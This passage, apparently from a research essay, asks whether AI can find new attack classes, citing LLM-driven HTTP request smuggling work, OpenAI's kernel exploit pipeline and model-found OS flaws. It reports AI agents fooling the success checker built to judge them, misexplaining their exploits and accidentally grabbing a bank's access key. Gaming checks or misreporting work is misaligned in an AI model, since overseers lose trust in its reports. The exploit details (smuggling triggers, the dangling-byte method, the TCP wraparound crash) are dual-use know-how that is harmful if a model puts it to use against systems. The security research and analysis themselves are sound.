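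The basic test sends an ordinary request that always gets the same response, sends a candidate trigger over a separate connection, and then repeats the ordinary request. If the response changes, the trigger may have contaminated another visitor's connection. The system then tries the trigger with standard forms of attack to see whether it can produce another, different response. Revizor tested processors in a similar way, by comparing runs that should have looked alike. Because the first test does not specify what contamination looks like, it can detect kinds of smuggling that Kettle had never seen.

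The system sent each site less than one request a second. At that speed, sending every candidate once would take just over eight hours, and most tests need several requests. Kettle also designed the system to alter the triggers at random and eventually combine them, which could produce more than a billion tests per site. Running them all would take over 30 years, so even with quick tests, the search depends on starting with good ideas.

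The system found about 700 vulnerable targets, or roughly 2 per cent of the sites. Some of the triggers were simple. According to one line in a standard, servers should distrust a request that combines an old version of HTTP with the Transfer-Encoding header. The obvious attack would have used the header to announce data sent in chunks, but the model also suggested using it to announce compressed data, and this worked on quite a few sites. A colleague of Kettle's used this method to reach an airport's internal staff pages, which contained details of flights, passengers and luggage. The cause was a flaw in a product called F5 BIG-IP.

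### The trigger that worked on more than 200 sites

The most productive trigger came from a sentence about responses. When a browser asks for several parts of a file, the server labels its response as multipart and puts a boundary line between the parts. The model proposed putting this label on a request, with properly separated parts in the body and the smuggled request after the last boundary.

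Kettle thought it made a lot of sense to put the smuggled request after the last boundary, since a server that followed the label would stop reading there and treat the rest as a new request. But this did not work on any target. A simpler form kept the label, left out the parts and put the smuggled request straight into the body. The front-end forwards the body, but the back-end behaves as if there were none and reads the body as the next request. This form worked on several makes of server and exposed more than 200 websites, including that of an American bank. Kettle does not say whether he or the program made the change, but the program may have, since it routinely tries triggers in known forms of attack.

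Kettle wrote that he would never have paid much attention to the original sentence, because it concerned responses and he had never seen that header cause smuggling. His experience would have led him to discard the best idea in the collection. The model was right that the label might confuse servers but wrong about the details of how. A reasoner with only documents might have produced the same proposal and judged the elaborate form more promising than the simple one. It could have checked this against the source code of an open-source server, but someone had to send the request to test most commercial products and the combinations that companies have installed.

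### From a flaw to proof of harm

The models were much worse at exploiting the 700 flaws than at suggesting triggers. Kettle gave agents (models that can run programs and act on the results) one of his attack tools and asked them to demonstrate response queue poisoning. They made beginners' mistakes, such as sending two requests on their own connection and treating the two normal responses as proof of an attack. Better instructions did not help. When he disabled the feature that caused the mistake, the agents concluded the attack was impossible and stopped.

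Kettle eventually had ordinary code, rather than the model, decide whether an attack had succeeded. The agents got around the first version, for example by giving it a description of a victim's response that also matched the attacker's own. After he added more checks, he reported no false positives. He also started each step afresh, with only the evidence and programs from the previous step, so that bad reasoning did not carry over.

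This stage produced one result that Kettle counts as a new technique. Response queue poisoning often fails because the back-end sends two responses in quick succession, and the front-end detects the extra one and closes the connection. An agent suggested 16 ways to make the attack more reliable, and the system tried all of them on every target. The only one that worked leaves the smuggled request one byte short. The back-end then cannot respond until the next visitor's request supplies the missing byte, and by that time the front-end is expecting a response.

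Kettle calls this the dangling-byte technique, but it was not entirely new. In 2005 Linhart and colleagues left a smuggled request one byte short for the next visitor to complete. They used this to run a script in the visitor's browser, whereas the agent used it to control when the second response arrives. The new use matters in practice, but the example shows that originality is hard to judge, even for someone who has spent four years on the subject.

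### Shared-Parser Confusion

In the cascade, Kettle asked the model to explain each finding and consider whether the explanation implied any other attacks. He gave it the evidence, the fragment that had inspired the trigger, and an instruction to extend the idea as far as logic allowed. The model made useful small connections but missed larger ones that Kettle could see. Telling it that it was not thinking big enough helped a little.

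The most important result came from the trigger with the multipart label. The model identified that the rule for this label was written for responses, and that a server using the same code to read requests and responses would wrongly apply it to requests. In some runs, it also proposed that an attacker could use a request to exploit any feature meant for responses.

Kettle named this idea Shared-Parser Confusion. It explained some behaviour that had puzzled him for years. For example, he had seen servers process the Set-Cookie header in requests, although websites use it in responses to store information in a browser. He searched for earlier work and found a partial overlap with a 2024 attack by the researcher Orange Tsai on Apache, a widely used web server. Tsai had not extended the idea to other servers.

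The contributions are fairly clear. The model proposed the trigger, and tests showed that it worked. The model then explained the result and sometimes generalised it. Kettle picked the general idea out of the model's suggestions, recognised its importance from cases he remembered, and checked whether it was valid and new. He wrote that "Neither of us would have discovered it alone." That seems true of what happened, though a perfect reader of open-source server code could have noticed the shared parsing and asked what would follow from it.

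PortSwigger's *Can AI Do Novel Research?* (2026), a summary of the study, calls Shared-Parser Confusion "a genuinely new class of vulnerability". In the full paper, Kettle describes it more cautiously as an attack concept that will probably lead to many more attacks. His caution is justified because the forms that worked on live sites were all request smuggling, which site owners can prevent by using a newer version of HTTP between their servers. By the definition used here, those forms are variants of a known class. Shared-Parser Confusion would count as its own class if researchers showed that it enabled other kinds of serious attack on unrelated products.

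The same stage produced two other ideas that have not yet led to a working attack. In one, a server copies an unchecked part of a request into the first line of its response. In the other, a front-end might store a few pieces of a page as if they were the whole page.

### What still needed Kettle

Kettle credits the system with finding many new triggers, the dangling-byte technique, and one new pattern of disagreement without his help. In that pattern, a server treats the length of a request as zero when the request gives the same correct length twice. But Kettle contributed indirectly to finding this pattern. BeyondTrust, a company whose products the system had already broken into, asked him how to reproduce the flaw in its products by contacting the faulty server directly. While working this out, he realised that two responses to what was clearly a single request would be suspicious. He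 added a check for this, and it soon flagged a server belonging to Meta.

Kettle's colleagues used the new pattern to break into a login server, and he wondered why his own system had not found it first. The model had proposed such triggers months earlier, but a bug in the evaluation stage had spoiled every request that gave the same length twice, so the triggers were not properly tested. When he fixed the bug, the system found one of them on most of a bank's public servers. While building its demonstration, it accidentally obtained one of the bank's access keys.

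Other discoveries depended on luck as well as human judgement. A bug garbled one of the proposed requests, and the garbled version made an investment website leak part of its memory. The system detected the leak only because the site also happened to vary its responses. Kettle then added a check for responses that mixed text with raw data. This led him to a server that sent two different responses to a single request without a disagreement about length. He calls this response forking and considers it a new kind of desync, but he could not turn it into an attack.

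Kettle added more checks, and one of them detected a previously unknown flaw in Apache Traffic Server, server software that many sites use as a front-end. The trigger came from a model that had not followed its instructions and had tried to write a different kind of attack. At each step, Kettle had to examine an odd result and then change what the program looked for. He thought a better design might have let the system make such changes itself, but he had not built one.

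The study's abstract describes some discoveries as entirely beyond AI's reach, but what AI could discover was changing while he worked. The protocol ruler was nearly out of reach for the first models he tested, and newer ones found it almost a third of the time with the right prompt. He advises people who want to avoid competing with AI at research to choose subjects in which a program can't easily check whether an idea has worked.

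### How far the results have been checked

Kettle designed the system, chose the test and judged what counted as new. His employer sells security-testing tools, and he says lessons from the project influenced a new commercial product. Hughes (2026) promoted the study in *Can AI invent new attack techniques?* on the company's website. None of this makes the results wrong, and Kettle reports many failures, but he and the company both benefit from an impressive conclusion.

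Outsiders have confirmed some of the flaws. Apache Traffic Server's developers fixed theirs, and the bank traced its problem to a misconfigured Citrix product. This supports the claim that the attacks worked, but it is little help in judging whether they were new or how much the AI contributed.

Early outside reactions were favourable. PentesterLab (2026), a security-training company, called the HTTP research good but considered the method a more important lesson, especially the finding that extra context can make a model less creative. Risky Business' *James Kettle on inventing new attack techniques with LLMs* (2026), an interview with Kettle himself, concluded that AI can do original security research, though not from a single prompt. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication, but Kettle has released the source code, so other researchers could attempt one.

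They could also test 30,000 triggers from an ordinary fuzzer on the same sites, a comparison Kettle did not run. Some of the 700 targets might have been vulnerable to almost any large collection of odd requests. A year earlier, in *HTTP/1.1 must die*, Kettle had already released a toolkit that finds such disagreements systematically. A fuzzer that changes characters at random would be unlikely to produce the multipart label, but one that took its vocabulary from the same standards might. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how many of the discoveries came from the model's ideas and how many from the scale of the testing.

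## AI agents that look for new techniques in kernels, phones and processors

Kettle's system had to guess from odd responses whether an attack on someone else's server had worked. An AI system that attacks an operating system on its own test machine gets a much clearer result, because it either gains control or doesn't. In October 2026 OpenAI used such tests in a large-scale search of the Linux kernel. The search found 948 distinct flaws, each with a working attack, and OpenAI said its agents had used at least ten techniques that appeared to be new.

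### The October run on Linux

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on 4 November, describes a pipeline of agents that finds flaws, builds attacks that exploit them and writes patches. The agents looked for flaws that let an ordinary user become root, the account with full control of a Linux machine.

The Linux kernel has more than 40 million lines of code. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) explains that one group of agents first selected the security-relevant parts that ordinary users can reach, about 7 per cent of the code. A second group read this code and reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours. Other agents tried to trigger each one in a virtual machine, and succeeded with 1,724, about three quarters, in 30 hours. The second group's reading seems to have been more accurate than that share suggests, since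 the model's analysis was wrong in only about 3 per cent of the remaining cases, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*.

The last group of agents wrote attacks on an ordinary desktop version of Linux with its usual protections on. They produced 1,169 attacks that gave root access and 291 that leaked information. The root attacks exploited 948 distinct flaws, which iTnews describes as one for each patch. The run cost $1,213,430, or just under $1,280 per flaw.

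Of these 948 flaws, 588 were previously unknown, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. By the time OpenAI finished its scan and manual checks, ten days after it began, other contributors had patched 61 of the flaws and people were publicly discussing another 299. Subtracting both from 948 leaves 588, which is probably how OpenAI arrived at the number. If so, other people had found more than a third of the flaws at about the same time. In May the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman had already remarked that different groups were reporting the same issues within days of one another. Fogh's explanation for the simultaneous discovery of Meltdown may apply here, since everyone was searching the same source code, probably with similar tools.

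All 948 flaws are instances of known classes. Each has its own patch, and nothing in the published accounts suggests a shared cause that was new to kernel developers.

The agents' reports were not always reliable. In an early run they claimed 200 successful attacks, but reviewers found that 20 of these had gained root access through an unknown flaw, not the one the agent was supposed to exploit, so the agents' explanations of those attacks were wrong. OpenAI then added an independent check that each attack used the intended flaw.

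### Ten new techniques

OpenAI's researchers found the ten techniques in a sample of 166 attacks. Neither they nor the outside experts on kernel attacks they consulted had seen the techniques before. OpenAI withheld the details for safety reasons. ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, gives a partial breakdown: five are "data-only" and one involves type confusion.

Many kernel attacks, such as return-oriented programming, make the processor jump somewhere it should not, so some defences check where jumps lead. A data-only attack does not alter the jumps. It changes information that the kernel relies on, such as its record of which user is running a program. Twillman's 1999 attack on ProFTPD similarly overwrote the server's record of the current user. The general idea is therefore old, and OpenAI's versions must be new in what they change or how they reach it. Type confusion,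 in which a program treats one kind of data as another, such as a number as an address, has also been a familiar problem for a long time.

Like return-oriented programming, these are techniques rather than new classes of attack, because an attacker needs a flaw in the kernel before using them. They could still matter a lot, since a technique that gets around a common protection can make many previously harmless flaws dangerous.

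The evidence that these methods are new is reasonable but limited. OpenAI has not named the experts, and attackers may already have been using some of the methods privately, as some did with format strings in 1999.

It is also unclear which model found the techniques. An earlier run in July had found 166 flaws, the same as the number of attacks in the sample. This may be a coincidence, but it suggests that the ten techniques came from the July run, which used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In that case, nobody may yet have examined most of the October attacks for new techniques. Clint Gibler of OpenAI wrote only that the agents "in this pipeline" had discovered and used the techniques, and that phrase could refer to either run.

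The agents needed no special equipment for any of this, because the kernel's source code is public and they could quickly test ideas on a virtual machine. Human experts could have done the same at any time, but there are few of them and each can follow up only a few ideas, so their time was probably the scarce resource.

### From 24 attacks to 948

OpenAI had reported much smaller numbers a few months earlier. Its *Patch the Planet* (2026), published in June, described 24 root attacks on Linux produced by a model called GPT-5.5-Cyber. The July run found 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,094 each. In October the agents found more than five times as many flaws, at less than half the cost per flaw.

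The larger budget explains only part of the increase. At July's price per flaw, the October budget would have paid for about 390 flaws. Kernel developers had also spent the three months between the runs fixing flaws, which should have made the search harder. OpenAI concluded that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. That is likely, but OpenAI may also have improved the pipeline in that time.

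A smaller test used a version of kernelCTF, a Google programme that pays for attacks on a hardened kernel. The agents produced 21 attacks that gained root access, in 112 hours and at a cost of $32,936. In 2026 the programme itself had accepted 26 attacks based on previously unknown flaws, from all entrants combined. The numbers are not quite comparable, because OpenAI had adapted the kernel for the test and the programme had not yet accepted its attacks, but the extra protections do not seem to have stopped the agents.

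OpenAI had a commercial interest in these results. TechRadar thought the report read like "guerilla marketing" for an unnamed model. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* identifies the model as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI unveiled a day after the report appeared. iTnews points out that outsiders cannot check the claims about new techniques because OpenAI has not published the techniques. The flaws are easier to confirm, since kernel developers have to examine each one before they accept a patch.

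### Flaws found by reading source code

Models can find some flaws by reading text, without running anything. Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes a single case, in which an OpenAI model with no tools found an unknown flaw in a Linux file-sharing server.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which could also run programs, found many more in 2026. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave it a program, its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. In a typical attempt, the model read the code, suspected a flaw, and ran the program to check. The researchers started many copies at once and told each to focus on a different file.

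The oldest flaw they describe had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a strong reputation for security. It lies in the code for TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic. TCP numbers the bytes it sends so that the receiver can confirm which ones have arrived. If some go missing, the receiver can confirm the ranges on either side, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps.

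When a confirmation arrived, OpenBSD checked that the end of the range was reasonable but did not check the start. The missing check was harmless unless a single confirmation both filled the only gap on the list and opened a new one. In that case the kernel tried to attach the new gap to an entry it had just deleted, and crashed. It should have been impossible for one confirmation to do both, because its range would have to start before the old gap and also after the last byte the receiver had confirmed.

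But TCP's numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 7 is five hours before 12 and five hours after 2. An attacker could choose a start about halfway round the range of possible numbers, and OpenBSD would treat it as both before the gap and after the last confirmed byte. Anyone who sent such a message could crash the machine.

A perfect reader could have deduced all of this from the source code at any time since 1998. Each part of the flaw is familiar to programmers, but someone had to see how a missing check, a deleted entry and a wrap-around worked together. The run that found it cost under $50, but that understates the cost of the search, because Carlini and colleagues could not know in advance which run would succeed. Their thousand runs on OpenBSD cost just under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings.

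Another example shows why reading can work better than fuzzing. FFmpeg, a widely used video program, divides each frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of pixels belongs to. It uses the number 65,535 to mean "no slice". If a frame has 65,536 slices, counted from zero, the last one also gets this number. FFmpeg then treats empty space as part of the picture and writes outside its own memory. Real videos have only a few slices per frame, so a fuzzer that makes random changes to videos is very unlikely to produce so many. The flaw went unnoticed for 16 years, even though FFmpeg is one of the most thoroughly fuzzed programs. Carlini and colleagues thought the flaw would be hard to turn into a useful attack.

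These flaws belong to known classes. Carlini and colleagues say that most of the flaws they discuss are memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Buffer overflows are the best-known example. One of the model's attacks on FreeBSD, another operating system, made skilful use of return-oriented programming, a method that has been public since 2007. The attack used 20 fragments of existing code, which the model split across several network messages.

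This is weaker evidence of the model's limits than it may seem, because the researchers chose to look for memory-safety errors. These are easy to confirm, since existing tools detect invalid memory accesses automatically. The team used the same kind of check on an earlier model's work, and all 112 flaws the team reported in Firefox were real. No such tool would exist for a new class of attack, so a team that wants reliable results has a reason to look for known ones instead.

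Copy Fail, a Linux flaw disclosed in April 2026, also belongs to a known class. According to daily.dev, an AI security tool found it in about an hour, and it is the same kind of flaw as Dirty Pipe, from 2022. Both involve the page cache, where the kernel keeps copies of files in memory. People who knew about Dirty Pipe had four years to look for another flaw like it.

### Side channels from iPhone documentation

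Source code is less useful for finding side channels, because it does not show how much a signal will vary on a real device. A system called SCAgent therefore combines reading with measurement. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* to look for ways one iPhone app can learn what the user is doing in another.

They assume that the victim has installed an ordinary-looking app, such as an audio player, that runs in the background and asks for no special permissions. Apple does not let such an app read another app's data or see how much memory and processor time that app uses. But it can read system-wide figures, which change when the user opens a website or another app.

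In SCAgent, one language model, the proposer, reads the system's documentation and suggests signals that might reveal a particular activity. A verifier then compares each suggestion with the documentation to catch invented features, and checks whether an ordinary background app could take the measurement. It also runs a short test to see whether the signal differs measurably between activities. SCAgent gives the proposer a summary of the failed suggestions so it can avoid similar mistakes.

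The system found 39 previously unreported ways of taking such measurements, across 24 system interfaces. Xu and colleagues then trained a program to recognise activities from these and already known signals. It identified which of 100 apps was in use with 98.1 per cent accuracy and which of 100 websites the user was visiting with 96.7 per cent accuracy. Random guessing would be right 1 per cent of the time if each was equally common.

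When one test left out every signal that earlier iPhone research had described, accuracy fell only to 95.0 per cent for apps and 90.1 per cent for websites. Most of the tests used versions of iOS that were several years old, but on the recent iOS 26.4.2 the full method identified websites with 96.5 per cent accuracy and apps with 82.0 per cent, though the app figure came from a much smaller set of recordings. The researchers told Apple about the signals in January 2026.

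Under the rule for recognising a new class, the 39 measurements are better described as new instances, though some may count as variants if they need a different fix. The rule depends on whether the cause was already known, and here it was well understood. Earlier studies on Android and the iPhone had shown that apparently harmless system figures reveal what a user is doing. Blocking each known signal would still have left a defender exposed, but a defender who acted on those studies by making all such figures less precise could have weakened the new signals as well.

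A patient reader could have listed many of the same interfaces as suspects. Only measurement could show which ones produced a usable signal, but the measurement needed just a phone and an app. As with the kernel flaws, SCAgent mainly saved labour. People already had the idea but had checked only the interfaces that seemed most promising.

### Agents that measure processors

Reading and measuring are harder to separate in attacks on processors. In *uGen*, Roy Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write working programs for attacks that had been public for years, including Spectre's bounds check bypass. The models often included the right parts of an attack but put them in the wrong order. In one Spectre program, GPT-4o placed the delay for the bounds check incorrectly, so the processor finished the check too early and never made the speculative read that the attack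 depends on.

To find out what the models lacked, Roy Dipta and colleagues tested four versions of their system on an ARM processor, running each version ten times. They counted a run as a success if it recovered at least half of the secret bytes.

| Agents | Notes on how the attack works | Special measuring tools | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | No | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| One | Yes | Yes | 5 of 10 |
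| Two | Yes | No | 1 of 10 |
| Two | Yes | Yes | 7 of 10 |

The measuring tools report properties such as cache size and read time. Agents without them could still compile and run programs, but usually failed even with the notes. For example, they assumed a threshold between fast and slow reads that suited Intel-style processors, when the right one for the ARM chip was nearly ten times lower. With only ten runs per version, the difference between five and seven successes means little, but the difference between one and seven is hard to attribute to chance.

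The agent without notes had every tool but failed in a different way, often blaming its mistakes on noise or on the processor's defences. Someone who does not know that the attack should work could easily accept such an explanation. To reduce this problem, one agent writes the program and another judges it.

uGen found nothing new, and its designers did not intend it to. The models they tested date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may need fewer notes. They would still need the measurements, unless someone had already published the right values for that particular processor.

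ProcReverser's agents design and run their own measurements to look for facts about a processor that its makers may not have published. Lyu and colleagues gave it 26 questions, such as how many return addresses a processor can store for its predictions. One agent plans an experiment, another reviews it, a third writes the test program, a fourth diagnoses failures, and a fifth interprets the results.

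The researchers noticed that the last agent tended to accept an explanation before anyone had ruled out the alternatives, so they required the system to record in advance what each explanation predicted. If two explanations with different answers predict the same result, the plan goes back for revision. A check like this might have helped Fogh in 2017, when his result of zero had more than one possible explanation.

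ProcReverser made five attempts at each of 16 questions about a commercial processor whose design is public, and 81.3 per cent of the attempts were correct. It also made five attempts at each of 20 questions about a simulated processor whose settings the researchers had hidden, and 83.0 per cent were correct. At least one attempt was right for 15 of the 16 questions and all of the 20. In normal use, nobody would know which attempt was right, so the percentage of correct attempts is the more relevant measure.

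Again, the agents discovered no new attack. People had chosen the 26 questions because the answers determine whether known forms of Spectre will work. But making such measurements was the main obstacle to finding branch target injection, and the results differ from chip to chip. In 2018 the RISC-V Foundation, which promoted an open instruction set, said that none of the RISC-V chips announced by then were vulnerable to Spectre or Meltdown. Researchers later demonstrated Spectre attacks on newer RISC-V chips, including two that Lyu and colleagues used. A system that can repeat the measurements on each new chip would save researchers much of this work, even if people still had to decide which questions to ask.

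### A fuzzing lab in a day

AI can also build the tools for such searches. In the Patch the Planet project, engineers at the security company Trail of Bits used GPT-5.5-Cyber to set up a complete fuzzing lab, with dozens of places to feed in test data and several versions of the software under test. The engineers set the goals and refined the instructions. The model chose where to look next based on reports of which code the tests had reached. The work took less than a day, and Trail of Bits estimated that it would take at least several weeks by hand.

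That estimate comes from a partner in the project, and nobody built the same lab by hand for comparison. A saving of this size is still plausible, because much of the work is writing small programs that connect a fuzzer to each part of the software. The engineers saw a similar effect with differential testing, which sends the same inputs to several programs that should behave alike. Each program needs its own connecting code, which the model wrote, and the engineers had results within days instead of the usual weeks or months.

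People at Trail of Bits still had to review every finding before passing it on, because the models also reported many flaws that were not real. Experiments also still depend on a rule for recognising a failure. Cheaper tools make it practical to try more rules, including unusual ones such as Ormandy's comparison of two versions of the same program, but a person or a model still has to think of them.

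Another of the project's tools deliberately searches for known causes by taking a flaw from the public CVE list, working out the pattern behind it, and looking for the same pattern in other programs. Trail of Bits found the models especially good at this. Had such a tool existed in 1999, it could have started from Twillman's fix for ProFTPD and found the flaw in WU-FTPD months before the first public attack.

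### Claims of a new class

None of these teams claims that an AI system found a wholly new class of attack by itself. The closest claim in 2026 is PortSwigger's description of Shared-Parser Confusion, but Kettle helped to find it, and it has so far produced only variants of request smuggling. OpenAI's ten techniques might include something more fundamental than the published descriptions suggest, but nobody outside the company can judge that until the details appear.

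Monthly disclosures of individual vulnerabilities, meanwhile, rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to figures from Google's threat intelligence group cited by ENTER.CO. If models were as good at finding new classes of attack as they are at finding individual vulnerabilities, one might expect at least one clear example of a new class by now.

This is weak evidence because most of the searches were unlikely to identify a new class. SCAgent looked only at figures that the phone gives to apps, and ProcReverser answered questions based on Spectre. OpenAI's kernel search used a more general test, which counted any attack that gave root access. But its agents worked through 5,034 separate parts of the kernel, and a new class may arise from how several parts interact, as request smuggling does. Sorting flaws by the patch they need also does little to show whether some of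 them share a cause that nobody has described. The 948 could include an early, unrecognised example of a new class, as the 1989 fuzzing results did with format strings.

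## How far reasoning could go without new experiments

The AI systems of 2026 cannot show directly what a reasoner far better than any human would discover, so part of the answer has to come from general argument. Since at least 2008, writers on AI have debated how far such a reasoner could go without new experiments, mostly using examples from physics and biology, where an experiment can take years. Many experiments on a computer take less than a second, so these arguments need some adjustment to apply to computer attacks.

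### The case that reasoning goes far

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, made the boldest version of this case in *That Alien Message*, a short story from May 2008. In the story, the stars start to flicker, one star each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. Over a month and a half, people record about four million bits, or half a megabyte. They use this and a few later messages to work out much of the physics of another universe, whose inhabitants are running ours as a simulation. Humans think so much faster than these aliens that half a billion years of human work fits into three alien days.

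Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis". Einstein's and Newton's predictions of how far an apple falls differ by about one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The superintelligence might think of general relativity because the mathematics is natural, but it would need other evidence to know that the theory was true. The claim was still drawing replies 15 years later, including *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023).

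Yudkowsky accepts that one more bit of evidence cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and that it can reveal nothing about a quantity "with which it has correlation exactly zero". For example, the published instruction set could not show which chips were vulnerable to Meltdown, because it was the same for chips that leaked and chips that did not. Patents and optimisation guides may contain faint clues, and a much better reasoner would learn more from them.

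The humans in the story also rely on experiments, although the aliens perform them. The humans read the aliens' physics papers, "learning far more from their experiments than they had", and secretly send orders to alien laboratories. Computer security comes up only as "some trivial cracking" of the aliens' network, with no account of how the humans did it.

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people could not foresee how a superintelligence would defeat them, because it would exploit things they understand poorly. The history of processors gives this argument some support, since Intel sold chips for more than a decade without noticing that they leaked data. But people often understand a subject poorly because they have few good measurements of it, and in those cases a superintelligence would also have less to reason from.

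### The case that it stalls

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, gave the opposite view its best-known name in *Thinkism* (2008), a post on his blog, The Technium. Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by thought alone, and Kelly rejected it. "Thinking about the potential data will not yield the correct data," he wrote. He argued that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Biologists could simulate a cell at any speed, but they would have to check the simulation against real cells, which live at their own pace.

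A reply on another blog, *Think Twice* (2013), suggests four ways to speed up experiments: run each one faster, make each more efficient, run many at once, and choose better ones. A higher intelligence might learn from ten experiments what a lesser one needs a thousand to learn. The reply argues that people overestimate how much data a good reasoner needs, and cites a study in which half of the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of six by seven pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants already knew Napoleon's face and only had to pick him out from the faces they remembered. Similarly, small clues would help a reasoner much more with variants of known attacks than with a new class.

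Kelly's point about calendar time matters little for most computer attacks, because a processor can run a Spectre test thousands of times a second, whereas a cell may take a day to divide. His point about missing data is much stronger. In a later post on The Technium, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, he added that the winners in science are sometimes the most persistent people, who "keep doing the experiment until it works". This fits the history of Meltdown, but it is hardly an argument against machines, which can keep experimenting without needing spare time.

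Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024, took a position between the two. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic. He asks how much a little more intelligence adds to a task when other things are scarce, as an economist might ask how much one more pilot adds to an air force that is short of planes. He lists five things that can limit the value of intelligence:

- the speed of the outside world
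- the need for data
- intrinsic complexity, as in chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as laws
- physical laws

Four of these clearly apply to the search for attacks. Kettle's testing was limited in speed, because he could send each website less than one request a second, and constrained by humans, because he could test only sites whose owners allowed it. Researchers need data when chip designs are undisclosed. Noise in a busy processor makes some measurements unpredictable in detail. Physical laws matter less, because they rarely rule out an attack that anyone has reason to try.

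Amodei also expects that, over time, "intelligence itself increasingly routes around the other factors". In biology this might mean replacing an animal trial with a test in a dish. Security researchers have already done something similar. Seaborn and Dullien reproduced Rowhammer on laptops instead of a special tester. Hassan's group used the natural leakage of memory cells as a clock, because the chip did not report when its defence was active.

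Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the limit later, at the point where people adopt a technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but took time to spread. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, rejects "fast takeoff" scenarios and describes the core of their thesis as a causal account of how AI and society affect each other. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan writes, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." Products improve through use, so slow adoption slows invention too. His example is the self-driving car, which had to learn on real roads.

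An AI system that attacks an operating system can learn by doing in a virtual machine, as OpenAI's agents did thousands of times within days. It does not have to wait for anyone to adopt it. The argument applies better to request smuggling, where the faults depend on which servers companies have installed together, and nobody can reproduce all those combinations in a laboratory.

Neither Kelly nor Amodei discusses computer security in these essays. Their disagreement is mostly about medicine, and someone could agree with Kelly about ageing and still expect a superhuman reasoner to find new attacks quickly.

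### When experiments take a fixed share of the time

A simple model makes Kelly's argument precise. Suppose a discovery takes a year, with nine months of thinking and three months of experiments that nobody can shorten. Someone who thinks ten times as fast finishes in 3.9 months, about a third of the time, and someone who thinks a hundred times as fast finishes in just under 3.1 months. Faster thinking can speed up the discovery at most fourfold, because the experiments still take three months.

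In general, if experiments take a fraction *f* of the time and thought becomes *s* times faster, the speed-up is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*).

As *s* grows, the speed-up approaches 1/*f*. Computer engineers call this formula Amdahl's law and use it for programs in which only part of the work can run in parallel. Amodei imagines AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed. When *f* is a quarter, going from 10 to 100 times human speed raises the speed-up only from 3.1 to 3.9.

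The model's weakness is that it treats *f* as fixed. Suppose the three months consisted of thirteen one-week tests, and a better reasoner sees that two of them would answer the question. The work then takes two weeks instead of 52, a speed-up of 26. Running tests in parallel also saves time. TREVEX's searches of 20 processor designs would take three weeks one after another but only about a day on 20 machines. Tests that each depend on the result of the last would still have to run in sequence.

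Amodei's own forecast shows that the limit should not be described as a fixed fraction. He is open to AI delivering 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one. Both would be a speed-up of 100 or more, so the formula does not distinguish between them. He has a fixed delay in mind, because some experiments have to follow one another, and a few rounds take a certain time however much else is going on. A round may take minutes for a processor leak, but for a new generation of memory chips it may mean waiting for the manufacturer.

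The model also ignores the time before somebody begins work, so it underestimates how much sooner reasoning could have found Spectre. Horn reported Spectre and Meltdown about five weeks after he opened Intel's manuals, but the facts behind the bounds check bypass had been public for about twelve years. Even if he had spent all five weeks on experiments, a reasoner who had asked the same question in 2005 would have been about twelve years ahead of him. For Rowhammer, the model overestimates how much time reasoning could have saved. The 2014 study found no flipped bits in modules made before mid-2010, and faster reasoning in 2005 would not have led manufacturers to shrink their memory cells sooner.

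### When the search is for one idea in a million

A second model treats discovery as a search through a million possible attacks. Exactly one works, each is equally likely to be the one, and each takes a minute to test. On average, the searcher needs 500,000 minutes, or about 347 days, to find it. A reasoner who can narrow the list to a thousand before testing anything needs about 500 minutes, or a little over eight hours. Better reasoning makes the search a thousand times faster, although each test still takes a minute.

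Small changes in the assumptions alter the result a great deal.

| How the searcher proceeds | Average time |
|---|---|
| Tests the whole list, one candidate at a time | 347 days |
| Tests a shortlist of 1,000 that is certain to contain the answer | 8 hours |
| Tests the same shortlist, but with a 10 per cent chance that the answer is not on it | 35 days |
| Tests the whole list on 1,000 machines | 8 hours |
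| Uses tests that each rule out half of the remaining candidates | 20 minutes |

In the third case the searcher has to go back to the full list one time in ten, and those failures account for nearly all of the average. The usefulness of a shortlist therefore depends on the judgement used to make it. Even Kettle, with years of experience, would have left out the multipart label that exposed more than 200 websites.

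The fourth case shows that machines can replace insight when each test takes little computing and doesn't depend on the results of the others. Renting a thousand computers to test 1,000 ideas at once gives the same benefit as being able to reject 999 of them without testing. This does not work when the test needs a rare chip or somebody else's website.

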